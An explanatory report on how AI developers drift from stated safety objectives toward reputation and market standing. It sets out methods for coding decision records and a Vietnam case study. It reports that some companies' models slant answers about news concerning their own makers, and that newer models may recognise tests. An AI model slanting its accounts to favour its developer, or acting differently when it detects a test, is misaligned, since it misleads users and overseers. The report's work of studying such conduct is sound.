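# How AI developers drift from stated safety objectives toward reputation and market standing

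## What it means to drift from a stated objective

An organisation drifts from its stated objective when something it first pursued as a means, such as revenue or reputation, starts to guide the decisions that the objective was meant to guide. The objective usually remains in the organisation's official documents. Sociologists and management scholars have described this pattern for more than a century in political parties, government offices, hospitals and charities, using terms such as goal displacement, decoupling and mission drift. Critics now say the same of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several of these companies wrote safety or the benefit of humanity into their founding documents and then became large commercial competitors. The companies mostly answer that a developer without money, customers and standing can do little to make AI safe. Either side could be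 right about a given decision, and judging which is right requires fairly precise terms.

### Five terms and a school

A *stated objective* is the purpose that an organisation has put on record in an authoritative document, such as a charter or a policy. If a school's charter commits it solely to its pupils' learning, then learning is the school's stated objective.

The school also gives grades. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) treats grades as a means of transferring knowledge, because they motivate students and give them feedback. Good grades also bring a school benefits such as applications from parents and praise in the local paper. Higher grades are a *secondary aim*, something an organisation pursues at first because it helps the stated objective. For companies, the usual secondary aims are reputation, credibility, revenue and market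 position.

The *means-end link* is the claim that pursuing the secondary aim advances the stated objective. In the school example, this means that working for higher grades makes pupils learn more. The claim can be true for some decisions and not others. A pupil who rereads a chapter on photosynthesis to raise her mark learns some biology, but one who buys a term paper gets the mark without learning anything. Kerr regards bought papers and plagiarism as a rational response to a system that rewards grades rather than knowledge.

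An organisation's *operative goal* is the goal its choices serve, whatever goal is written in its documents. To find a school's operative goal, an observer would ignore the charter and watch the trade-offs the head teacher makes: which lessons she cuts, which teachers she promotes, and what she spends the last of the budget on.

*Drift*, finally, is a change over time in which a secondary aim comes to determine choices that the stated objective was supposed to determine. In the school, the head might introduce a termly test because she cannot otherwise tell who is falling behind. Parents ask for the results, so she publishes them, and applications rise. A few years later she cuts laboratory work, which the test does not cover, and advises weaker pupils to drop physics before the exam. She had a reason for each step, and at the start the reason was learning. By the end, though the charter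 has not changed, she is choosing grades even where pupils learn less as a result.

Under this definition, drift can happen without bad faith, and it can be partial. The same school head might plan the timetable around grades and still hire teachers for how well they teach.

### What organisation theory adds

The sociologist Robert Michels gave an early account of how organisations drift from their aims in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, which were committed to democracy and revolution. A mass party cannot put every decision to its members, so it hires officials. The officials come to know things that ordinary members do not, they depend on the party for a living, and they grow wary of any action that might destroy it. The leaders end up preserving the organisation for its own sake rather than as a means to its members'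 goals. Michels called the resulting rule by a few an "iron law". That was too strong, since Seymour Martin Lipset and his co-authors described an American printers' union that stayed democratic, and later research found that some established labour unions could recover their radicalism.

Bureaucracies need reliable conduct, so they train their staff to follow rules strictly. The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1940 that staff in time come to value the rules more than the purpose behind them, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". He called this the displacement of goals, and thought it made officials rigid and slow to adjust. For example, a teacher might file a plan for every lesson because the rules require one, whether or not the plan helps anybody learn. Merton's argument matters for safety in particular because a safety procedure is only a means, and staff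 can complete every form while losing sight of the hazard.

If an organisation's conduct can differ from its documents, researchers need a way to identify the goals its people actually work towards. Charles Perrow called these operative goals, as distinct from official goals, which correspond to the stated objective. He argued in 1961 that researchers should look for them in an organisation's operating policies, and he offered a rough way to predict them. An organisation's technology and stage of growth determine whether its most pressing task is raising capital, winning legitimacy, finding skilled people or coordinating the work. Whoever handles that task gains power, and those who hold power determine the range of operative goals. A school that is short of money, for example, will listen to the people who can raise it. Kerr adds that official goals tend to stay vague because a vague goal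 offends nobody, whereas an operative goal makes plain where the money will come from and which other goals will go unfunded.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that many organisations have elaborate formal structures with little connection to daily work because those structures bring legitimacy and resources. An organisation gains both by having the departments, programmes and procedures that its society regards as proper, whether or not these are effective. A university that hires a Nobel laureate, for example, may attract grants and brighter students while getting less teaching for its money. Because the proper structure often interferes with the work, the organisation lets the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers inspect less, delegate to professionals and describe their goals loosely, as when schools are said to produce students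 rather than learning.

People in an organization whose practice differs from its policy are not necessarily frauds. Those who believe in the institution often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and the arrangement depends on everyone assuming good faith. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies help sustain it by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, since inspection would disturb a stable relationship. This gap between policy and practice, called decoupling, is different from drift because it can exist from the first day and never widen. But where nobody compares policy with practice, drift can go a long way before anyone notices.

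Dependence on funders can also cause drift. Tremblay Boire (2014) applies Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's resource dependence theory to nonprofit organisations. An organisation that needs something it cannot easily get elsewhere becomes subject to the preferences of whoever controls the supply, and it will alter its goals to survive. On this view, mission drift is normal and expected. Writers on corporate law use the term "amoral drift" when the pursuit of profit draws a company away from its social purpose. The theory is better at explaining why organisations face pressure to drift than at explaining whether they do. An organisation with several funders depends less on each of them, so Tremblay Boire presents diversification as a defence.

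Research on mission drift began mostly with social enterprises, such as microfinance lenders that moved towards larger loans and wealthier clients. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), extended the idea to organisations of every kind. They define mission drift as a discontinuity that outside audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. In their model, audiences judge both whether the organisation is being true to itself and whether it is responding to a changing world, and the two judgements can differ. Drift may therefore damage an organisation's reputation for authenticity but still help it survive. They also predict that very poor organisations will change their core activities because they depend on outsiders for money, and that very rich ones will do so because they have no need to turn down pet projects. Organisations in between have the most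 reason to keep to their core business.

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) replied in *Anchors Aweigh?* that this treats a mission too simply, as a single orienting purpose. Their objection matters in practice. If a school's charter names both learning and the care of poor children, a head who spends less on laboratories and more on free meals has chosen between two stated objectives, and may not have been pursuing any secondary aim.

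Defining drift by what audiences perceive has another problem. Grimes and colleagues themselves say that outsiders forgive a change more readily when leaders coordinate it and announce it as building on the past. A company with skilled communications staff could therefore drift a long way and still look authentic, while one that communicates badly could appear to have drifted after a sound decision. Drift in the sense used for the school depends on what actually decided the choices, whether or not outsiders can see it.

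### Why safety is easy to displace

Two of Kerr's explanations for badly designed rewards apply closely to safety: managers like simple standards they can count, and they notice visible behaviour more than hidden behaviour. His examples include firms that hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects, and firms that hope to hear bad news early but reward good news, whether or not it is true.

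Success in safety is harder to measure than market standing or reputation, because a prevented accident leaves nothing to count. Developers see revenue and customer numbers daily, their product's rank on public tables, and praise within hours of a launch.

A clean safety record proves little. Suppose that a firm runs a 2 per cent risk of a serious accident each year, independently of other years, and that a costly precaution would halve the risk. With the precaution, the chance of ten years without an accident is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent. Without it, the chance is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. Ten clean years are likely either way, and only about 1.1 times as likely with the precaution. A manager looking back over the decade therefore learns almost nothing about whether the precaution was worth having, but sees its cost in the accounts every quarter.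 The clean record may even make the precaution look unnecessary, which can lead to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs that have so far done no harm.

Meyer and Rowan argue that when an organisation's output is hard to appraise, as with schools and research and development units, its success depends more on the confidence it inspires. When customers can easily judge the output, they gain some control over the producer. Safety work also seems hard to appraise. Outsiders can readily see that a company has a safety team and a published policy, but they can much less easily tell whether these make its products safer.

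Safety is not always displaced. Kerr's doctors err toward caution: they know that calling a sick patient well can bring guilt and a malpractice suit, so they tolerate often calling well patients sick. People may take too much care where harm is quick, visible and traceable to one person's decision. The argument for displacement is strongest where harm is rare, delayed or impossible to trace to the person who took the risk.

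### What drift is not

An organisation that openly changes its objective has revised it rather than drifted from it. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and the foundation paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. Field trials showed in 1955 that the vaccine worked, and in 1958 the foundation announced a turn to birth defects. It continues today as the March of Dimes. Its officers may simply have wanted to keep a good organisation alive, as Michels would have suspected, but the foundation had largely achieved its old objective and told the public about the new one, so donors could decide whether to keep giving.

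When a company revises its mission after making the decisions that the revision would justify, it may only be recording a drift that has already happened. Google's original mission was to organise the world's information. As Grimes and colleagues recount, the company moved into robotics, health and biotechnology before its co-founder Larry Page suggested that it had outgrown its mission statement. Facebook adopted a new mission statement in response to criticism, including criticism of how it handled users' data.

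Drift also differs from lying from the start, because it requires an earlier period in which the stated objective decided some choices. Someone who opens a school in order to sell certificates has not drifted, because learning never decided anything there. Kerr lists hypocrisy as a separate cause of odd reward systems, and gives the example of judges who promise to be tough on crime while defence attorneys fund their campaigns. Telling drift from deceit therefore requires looking at the organisation's early choices, preferably ones that involved a sacrifice.

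A plain error can have the same results as drift. Suppose the head teacher buys a new reading course because she believes it teaches reading well, but it teaches reading badly. Pupils learn less, even though she chose it to help them learn. If she sees the evidence and drops the course, she only made a mistake. If she keeps it because it looks modern and parents like it, the purchase that began as an error has become part of a drift. The hardest cases to judge are those in which she never asks for the evidence, because people are slow to check a belief that suits them, and an outsider may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one.

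### The hard question

Pursuing a secondary aim can help an organisation meet its stated objective. A school with terrible grades loses its pupils, then its funding, and eventually closes, so governors who spend an evening on exam results may be doing so to protect learning. The presence of a secondary aim in a *decision record*, meaning any document that shows what an organisation decided and why, is therefore not enough to show that the organisation has drifted from its objective.

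It also proves little if a school's governors never mention a secondary aim. They know which reasons look respectable, and may still explain every decision in terms of learning after the school has drifted a long way.

To identify drift in an actual case, one must determine whether the people making a decision were pursuing the secondary aim as a means to the stated objective or had begun to pursue it for its own sake. Most decisions cannot settle this because the same action serves both aims. Good teaching, for example, improves both learning and grades. Decisions are informative when the two aims call for different actions, and these are called *divergence cases*. It also helps to know whether anyone tested the claim that the secondary aim serves the objective or merely repeated it. A head teacher who asks each year whether pupils with better grades really know more is treating grades as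 a means. If nobody has asked for ten years, grades may still serve learning, but that claim no longer guides the school's decisions.

### Developers, releases and safety frameworks

In this report, an AI model is a computer program that a company trains on very large amounts of data to write text, produce code or carry out tasks. A *frontier developer* is a company that builds some of the most capable current models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are frontier developers. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and each has made public commitments about safety.

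A developer *releases* a model when it makes the model available to people outside the company. It may put the model in a chat product, sell other firms access to the model for use in their software, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. It may also release the model to a small group of testers first and to the public later. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall files that strangers have already copied. Safety and market position conflict most often at release, because further testing takes time and a rival may launch first.

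A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. A framework can be much more specific than a charter that promises to benefit humanity, which rules out very few decisions. It can require a certain test before a certain step, and a reader can then check whether the developer complied. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, so the date of a change, and whether it came before or after the decision it affected, matters as much as the wording.

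## How drift is found in decision records

To find drift, an investigator compares the reasons people in an organisation recorded with the choices they made, over enough years for a change to show. It is safer to establish what the objective was, then collect and code the records, and only then examine the divergence cases, where the objective and the secondary aim called for different actions. An investigator who instead starts from a scandal and works backwards will almost always find money or reputation in the files, because every organisation's files mention them.

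### Fixing the objective and sorting the records

The investigator begins with an early authoritative text, such as a charter, and writes down what the organisation committed to. A current text is less useful because an organisation that has drifted may have rewritten its objective to match what it now does. OpenAI, for example, has changed the mission statement in its annual tax filings more than once. If the early text names two objectives, both count, and choosing one over the other is not drift. If a charter is too broad to judge a particular launch against, the investigator also needs a more specific document from the same period, such as the developer's first safety framework.

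Next, the investigator gathers every available decision record and sorts them by date and intended reader. Sorting by date separates contemporaneous reasons, which people wrote down when they made the decision, from reasons they gave later, when they knew the outcome and who was blaming them. A later account may be honest, but faulty memory or self-interest is more likely to have distorted it.

People explain the same launch differently to a colleague, a board, a regulator and the public. This need not be dishonest, since a board wants to know the cost and the public wants to know whether the product is safe. Comparing a 2019 email with a 2025 press release therefore proves very little about drift, because both the year and the reader have changed. It is better to compare documents written for the same reader, such as board papers from different years or successive versions of the same policy.

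### Coding the reasons

The investigator then gives each stated reason in the records one of three codes. The examples in the table come from an imaginary developer whose stated objective is to build AI safely.

| Code | What the coder looks for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The reason appeals directly to the stated objective | "We should wait, because the model still helps people write malicious software." |
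| Linked secondary aim | The reason names a secondary aim and says how it serves the objective | "We should launch in May, because the revenue will pay for a larger safety team." |
| Unlinked secondary aim | The reason names a secondary aim and stops there | "We should launch in May, because our rival launches in June." |

Coders record what the writer wrote, not what they suppose the writer meant. This can be hard, because a phrase like "We have to stay at the frontier" may be shorthand for a long argument that everyone in the room already knew. A sensible rule is to code such a reason as unlinked unless the same document gives the argument, and to treat an unlinked reason as only a weak hint of drift. A linked reason may still rest on a false claim. The code shows only that somebody stated the means-end link, so if a document says that revenue will pay for a larger safety team, the investigator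 has to check separately whether it did.

Counting codes shows how an organisation's language changes over time, but not how much each reason mattered to a decision. A writer can mention safety ten times and revenue once in a memo about a decision made mainly for revenue. Officials rarely give their aims numerical weights, though an American official did so for the Vietnam War in 1965.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published a more exact way of recording means-end links in *Structure of Decision* (1976). His coders extracted every causal claim from policy documents and transcripts, including a British committee's debates about Persia in 1918. They drew each concept as a point and each claim as an arrow, marked with a plus sign if the speaker thought more of one thing brings more of the other and a minus sign if it brings less. A reader can find the claimed effect of a policy on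 a goal by following the arrows from the policy to the goal and multiplying their signs.

For the imaginary developer, an early memo might claim that launching early raises revenue, revenue raises spending on safety research, and research raises safety. All three signs are plus, so this path is positive. The same memo might add that launching early reduces testing time and that testing time raises safety. A minus times a plus makes this second path negative, so the writer has noticed a trade-off. If the map of a memo written five years later runs from launching early to revenue to market share, with no arrow to safety, the investigator can say which claim has disappeared and when. Like the three codes, a map shows only what people asserted, often while trying to win an argument.

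### Checking that coders agree

Coding involves judgement, so two people should code the same records separately. The share of reasons on which they agree overstates their reliability, because two people who assigned codes at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement. Here are invented results for two coders and 100 reasons.

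| | Coder B: objective | Coder B: linked | Coder B: unlinked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: objective | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Coder A: linked | 5 | 18 | 7 | 30 |
| Coder A: unlinked | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 29 | 23 | 100 |

The coders agree on 40 + 18 + 12 = 70 reasons, so observed agreement is 0.70. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two coders' shares for each code and add the results: 0.50 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.373. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

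(0.70 − 0.373) / (1 − 0.373) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, and that many researchers still use, 0.52 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and the pattern of disagreement is more useful. Coder A called 20 reasons unlinked, but coder B agreed on only 12 of them, and unlinked reasons matter most for drift. The coders should tighten their definition of a link and try again on fresh documents before anyone draws a trend from their counts.

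### Examining the divergence cases

The investigator lists the divergence cases, in which safety and reputation or market standing favored different choices, and records which aim the developer followed in each. Counting the reasons given for decisions cannot show this. Each entry should rest on documents from before the decision. A launch is not a divergence case if nobody at the time had any reason to think it was unsafe, even if it went badly.

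The list also needs a rule for what to include, such as every major release in a six-year period. An investigator who picks only the releases that caused an outcry will miss the launches that managers quietly postponed, which are evidence against drift. The size of each sacrifice also matters, because delaying a release by a week shows much less commitment to safety than giving up a year's revenue.

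The investigator then compares early cases with late ones. This comparison is harder to interpret if the company has grown quickly, because the same delay can cause a much larger loss. By delaying a release for a month, a small laboratory might lose some press coverage and a large one several billion dollars. If managers would always have accepted the first loss and never the second, the company's growth has changed their choices without changing their priorities. This still counts as drift, but replacing the managers would do little about it.

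### Signs of drift

Some patterns in the records suggest drift before the investigator has settled the divergence cases. Each also has an innocent explanation that needs checking.

One possible sign of drift is that the reasons for a decision change while the decision stays the same. A developer might say that it must launch in May because a group of hospitals needs the model. If the hospitals then pull out, one would expect somebody to ask whether May still makes sense. If the company keeps the date and now says that May suits its security testing, something else probably fixed the date. But a decision can have several good reasons, and people tend to mention whichever is most persuasive at the time. A changed reason is therefore stronger evidence when the first reason was the only one on record.

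Later documents may also omit the purpose a goal was meant to serve. For example, early plans say that the company sells products to fund safety research, while later plans give only the sales targets. The omission is weak evidence of drift by itself, because people stop writing down what everybody knows. It is much stronger evidence if they have also stopped checking whether the sales fund safety research.

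Timing matters most when an organisation loosens a threshold. A limit on dangerous capabilities doesn't constrain a developer while its models are far below it, so the developer learns how much it values the limit only when a model gets close. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its Preparedness Framework to let it consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The new rule is a *competitor-contingent commitment*, a safety commitment that applies or lapses depending on what other developers do. Safety experts disagreed about the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it. Before counting the change as a sign of drift, an investigator would want to know how close OpenAI's next model was to the old limit.

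People also study a rule most closely when it is about to apply to them, so they often find its faults then. Anthropic's revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly raise this problem. It helps to ask whether new evidence prompted the change, and whether the developer replaced the precaution it removed with another demanding one.

Finally, the records may contain no condition for stopping. Someone who pursues revenue for the sake of safety should be able to describe a situation in which more revenue would no longer be worth the risk. If no document in ten years describes one, the safety goal is not limiting the pursuit of revenue. A written condition is not enough on its own. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the August 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half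 the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### Reasons in court

American courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), after the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let the managers of a utility holding company benefit fully from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission relied on principles it believed earlier courts had laid down for people who manage other people's property. The Court found that those cases did not go so far, and it refused to consider other grounds that the Commission's lawyers offered in court. The Commission then reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.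 The rule stops lawyers from supplying reasons afterwards, but an agency can still get the decision it wanted by issuing it again with better reasons.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is closer to the problem of drift. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had asked for it to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the record showed that Ross had begun working to add the question soon after he took office, and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for one that would request it. The Court concluded that the only reason he had given "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back, even though it thought the evidence before him could have supported adding the question.

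The Court also said that judges may not reject an official's stated reason merely because he had unstated reasons as well. That is a good rule for studying companies, whose managers nearly always have commercial reasons for a launch. Ross lost because the sequence of events did not fit the reason he gave. Investigators of AI developers usually have less evidence than the justices did. No general law requires a company to explain why it launched a product, and a full internal record seldom becomes public without a lawsuit.

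### How much each piece of evidence is worth

In political science, *process tracing* means testing an explanation of a single case against detailed evidence of how the case unfolded. Stephen Van Evera's 1997 guide to research methods named several kinds of test, including the *hoop test*. An explanation that fails a hoop test is rejected, but passing does little to confirm it. For a claim of drift to pass one such test, the developer must have favored the secondary aim in at least one divergence case. If the developer postponed every launch that its safety staff objected to, the claim fails.

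Passing a *smoking-gun test*, by contrast, strongly supports the explanation, while failing it barely weakens it. An example would be an email in which a chief executive accepts that company policy calls for another month of testing but orders the launch anyway to beat a rival, without saying how that would make anyone safer. Few executives write such emails, so not finding one is only weak evidence against drift. Most of the signs in the previous list are weaker evidence than such an email, the kind Van Evera called a "straw in the wind."

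Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator puts the chance that a developer has drifted at 30 per cent before she opens its email archive. She thinks a developer that has drifted has a 20 per cent chance of leaving an incriminating email, and one that has not drifted has a 2 per cent chance, because people sometimes write careless things.

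Out of 1,000 such developers, 300 would have drifted, and 60 of those would have left the email. Of the 700 that had not drifted, 14 would have left one anyway. If she finds the email, the probability of drift rises from 30 per cent to 60 / (60 + 14), or about 81 per cent. If she searches the whole archive and finds nothing, it falls only to about 26 per cent, because 240 of the remaining 926 developers have drifted.

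The answer depends heavily on the guess about how many developers that had not drifted would leave a careless email. If the guess is 10 per cent, finding such an email raises the probability of drift only to 46 per cent. Someone who thinks the company is being smeared and someone who thinks it is hiding something will disagree about the guess, and it is useful for them to say so. Investigators can also count the same evidence twice. A second email from the same executive the next morning adds little, because anyone who had read the first would have expected it.

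### Outside checks on AI developers

Several outside groups already do parts of this work. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI drawn up by the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0 and Google with 76.7. Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3.

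The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, since the paper also reports that no company scored above 66.7 per cent, which limits the average to about 21 per cent.

Two of the researchers independently gave the same yes-or-no score in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial, but two people who each say yes about 53 per cent of the time, roughly the rate in the final scores, would agree by chance about half the time. On that assumption kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.51, which is only moderate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement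 to the commitments, which are often vague. For instance, it is hard to say what would count as "advancing privacy".

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and a company can raise its score by publishing more. The scorers gave credit for good steps even when the company's other conduct contradicted them. The study measures how well companies documented their compliance at one date. To detect drift, somebody would have to repeat it with the same indicators.

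The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a recurring assessment of AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered from public sources and a company survey up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers keeping control of very advanced systems.

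In the text accompanying its grades, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some made the pledge depend on competitors. This is the finding most relevant to drift because it shows written commitments changing over time, although it does not reveal the motive. The grades are harder to use. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the reviewers agreed. The institute also intends the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations, which may well improve their conduct but also gives them a reason to pursue the grade itself, the problem Kerr described in schools.

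Version trackers record changes to the policies themselves. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated copies of company documents, gives each a digital fingerprint that changes if the text does, and labels the severity of each change. Its 5 September 2026 entry for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework records the removal of a "Loading…" message from the page. Software will catch every such edit, so a person still has to decide which ones matter. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers. Nine specify how often the developer will run its tests, and all 12 include a procedure for updating the policy, so a revision is not in itself a breach.

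The Midas Project, a watchdog group, uses a tracker called Watchtower to record both broken and changed commitments. Gallagher describes a case from February 2026, when Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for difficult problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When asked about them, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further ones. Both statements may be true, but Google added to its explanation without changing its decision.

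In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

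Gallagher concludes that companies seem to break their commitments when these conflict with shipping a model. The cases are worrying, but they cannot show how often this happens, because a list of broken commitments leaves out the times when a company kept one despite such a conflict.

### Where the records mislead

People write many of these documents with an audience in mind. A *system card*, for example, is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Samadi (2026) points out in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that a system card compresses a much larger internal file, so a reader may see the outcome without the evidence that led to it. Companies are especially unlikely to write about the risk that developers will race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, coded 539 public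 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks, and almost none of the companies acknowledged this one. The sample leaves out developers that are not listed on a stock exchange, but an investigator still should not conclude much from a public document that never mentions rivals.

Leaked and litigated documents are less polished, but somebody selected them. A departing employee takes the emails that made her angry, and lawyers on each side quote the sentences that help their client. If leakers search for damaging emails, even a company that has not drifted is fairly likely to have one in the newspapers, so its appearance there is weaker evidence of drift. The surrounding messages, when available, help correct for this selection.

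Other records never become available. People settle things by telephone, companies delete old messages, and developers may publish less. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added criteria and companies between those years, so part of the fall may come from those changes. When files are missing, the investigator has to ask whether they would probably look like the rest. A gap in the month before a disputed launch is more suspicious than gaps spread evenly over ten years, though it may still be an accident.

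Hindsight affects how investigators read the files. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people who knew how a historical episode had ended thought that ending had been more likely than did people who didn't know. Someone reading a memo after an accident will likewise see a clear warning in a sentence that looked routine among fifty others. People coding the documents can guard against this by reading them with the outcome removed and mixed with documents from launches that went well.

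Coding a large archive by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers increasingly use language models for part of it. Saeri and colleagues had a model code each relevant passage, then had people check every classification. When the archive belongs to an AI developer, the model may come from that developer or a rival.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether this kind of conflict of interest affects what models write. They gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies and asked about them in 25 ways, such as whether the author seemed fair or whether the reader should cancel a subscription. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. After adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was, they measured how much more favourable a company's models were when the story concerned their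 own maker, on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimate was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. They found no significant effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

The experiment does not show why this happens. A company might train for it, or it might have an ordinary source, such as employees' writing in the training data. At the four companies whose models showed the effect, the newest models showed it least. This could be an improvement, or it could mean that newer models more often recognise a test.

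Coding a memo is also a different task from discussing a news story. Finke and Casper checked the models that did their scoring and found no sign that the models graded answers about their own makers more leniently. Assigning one of three codes under written definitions resembles that scoring, so the risk of favouritism may be small. The risk is probably larger when an investigator asks a model to summarise a long email thread or to say what an executive meant, because a generous reading can add a means-end link that nobody wrote. An investigator can remove company names, use models from several developers, and have people code a sample by hand. If a developer's own model finds more stated links in that developer's memos than the human coders do, the investigator should not use its codes.

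## Vietnam, 1964 to 1966: credibility takes the place of the war aim

The Pentagon Papers are an unusually full record of how a government decided to go to war. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered this secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Its roughly 7,000 pages quote and reprint memos that officials wrote while they were still making up their minds, so many of the reasons in them date from the time of the decisions. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the study, leaked it, and newspapers began printing it in June 1971. In March 1964 the government's written aim was to keep South Vietnam independent. A year later, one of McNamara's closest advisers gave most of the weight to protecting America's reputation.

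### The aim of March 1964

South Vietnam's government was losing ground to the Viet Cong, Communist-led insurgents whom North Vietnam supported. In a report to President Lyndon Johnson on 16 March 1964, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, McNamara estimated that the Viet Cong controlled or dominated about 40 per cent of the territory. He defined the American objective as "an independent non-Communist South Vietnam", which did not have to host Western bases or join a Western alliance. Johnson approved the report's recommendations the next day, and *National Security Action Memorandum No. 288*, by his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy (1964), directed the agencies to carry them out. A directive of November 1963, reprinted in the online collection *Vietnam War*, had already named helping the South Vietnamese win as the "central object" of American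 policy there.

Credibility was part of the argument from the start. McNamara warned that if South Vietnam fell, most of Southeast Asia would probably become Communist or come to terms with Communism. He thought this would probably have been true even if the United States had stayed out. But a loss would now do more harm, because heavy American involvement had led other countries to regard the war as "a test case" of whether the United States could help a nation defeat a Communist insurgency. McNamara added that domestic factors raised the stakes further, without saying what they were.

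Roger Hilsman, who was leaving his post as Assistant Secretary of State that week, explained in a letter how credibility could serve the objective. He thought America's troubles in the region came mainly from friends' and enemies' doubts about whether it would fight. Removing those doubts, he argued, would make the Communists more cautious and might make the region's problems soluble. He wanted to station American forces in Thailand as a signal, but he called a strong military posture there "an instrument, not an objective". He also gave a condition for stopping, saying the posture would have served its purpose once Thailand and its neighbours could maintain their own independence.

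The stated objective still ruled out some choices. Officials planning the bombing of North Vietnam in late 1964 rejected withdrawal almost without discussion. According to the Defense Department's *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, they did so because withdrawal directly contradicted the March commitment to an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam.

### McNaughton's percentages

In a draft of 4 January 1965, *A Pentagon Official Observes the Situation in South Vietnam*, Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs John McNaughton (1965) listed two American stakes in the country: "buffer real estate" near Thailand and Malaysia, and "our reputation". He wrote that reputation mattered more, and that it depended on both whether and how South Vietnam was lost. His best estimate was that the country was being lost. He thought America's reputation would suffer least if it kept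 supporting the government while the generals in Saigon continued to "behave like children", presumably because the failure would then look like theirs.

In his 1964 report, McNamara treated keeping South Vietnam independent as the way to protect America's reputation. By January 1965 McNaughton was separating the two aims and considering how to protect that reputation while losing South Vietnam.

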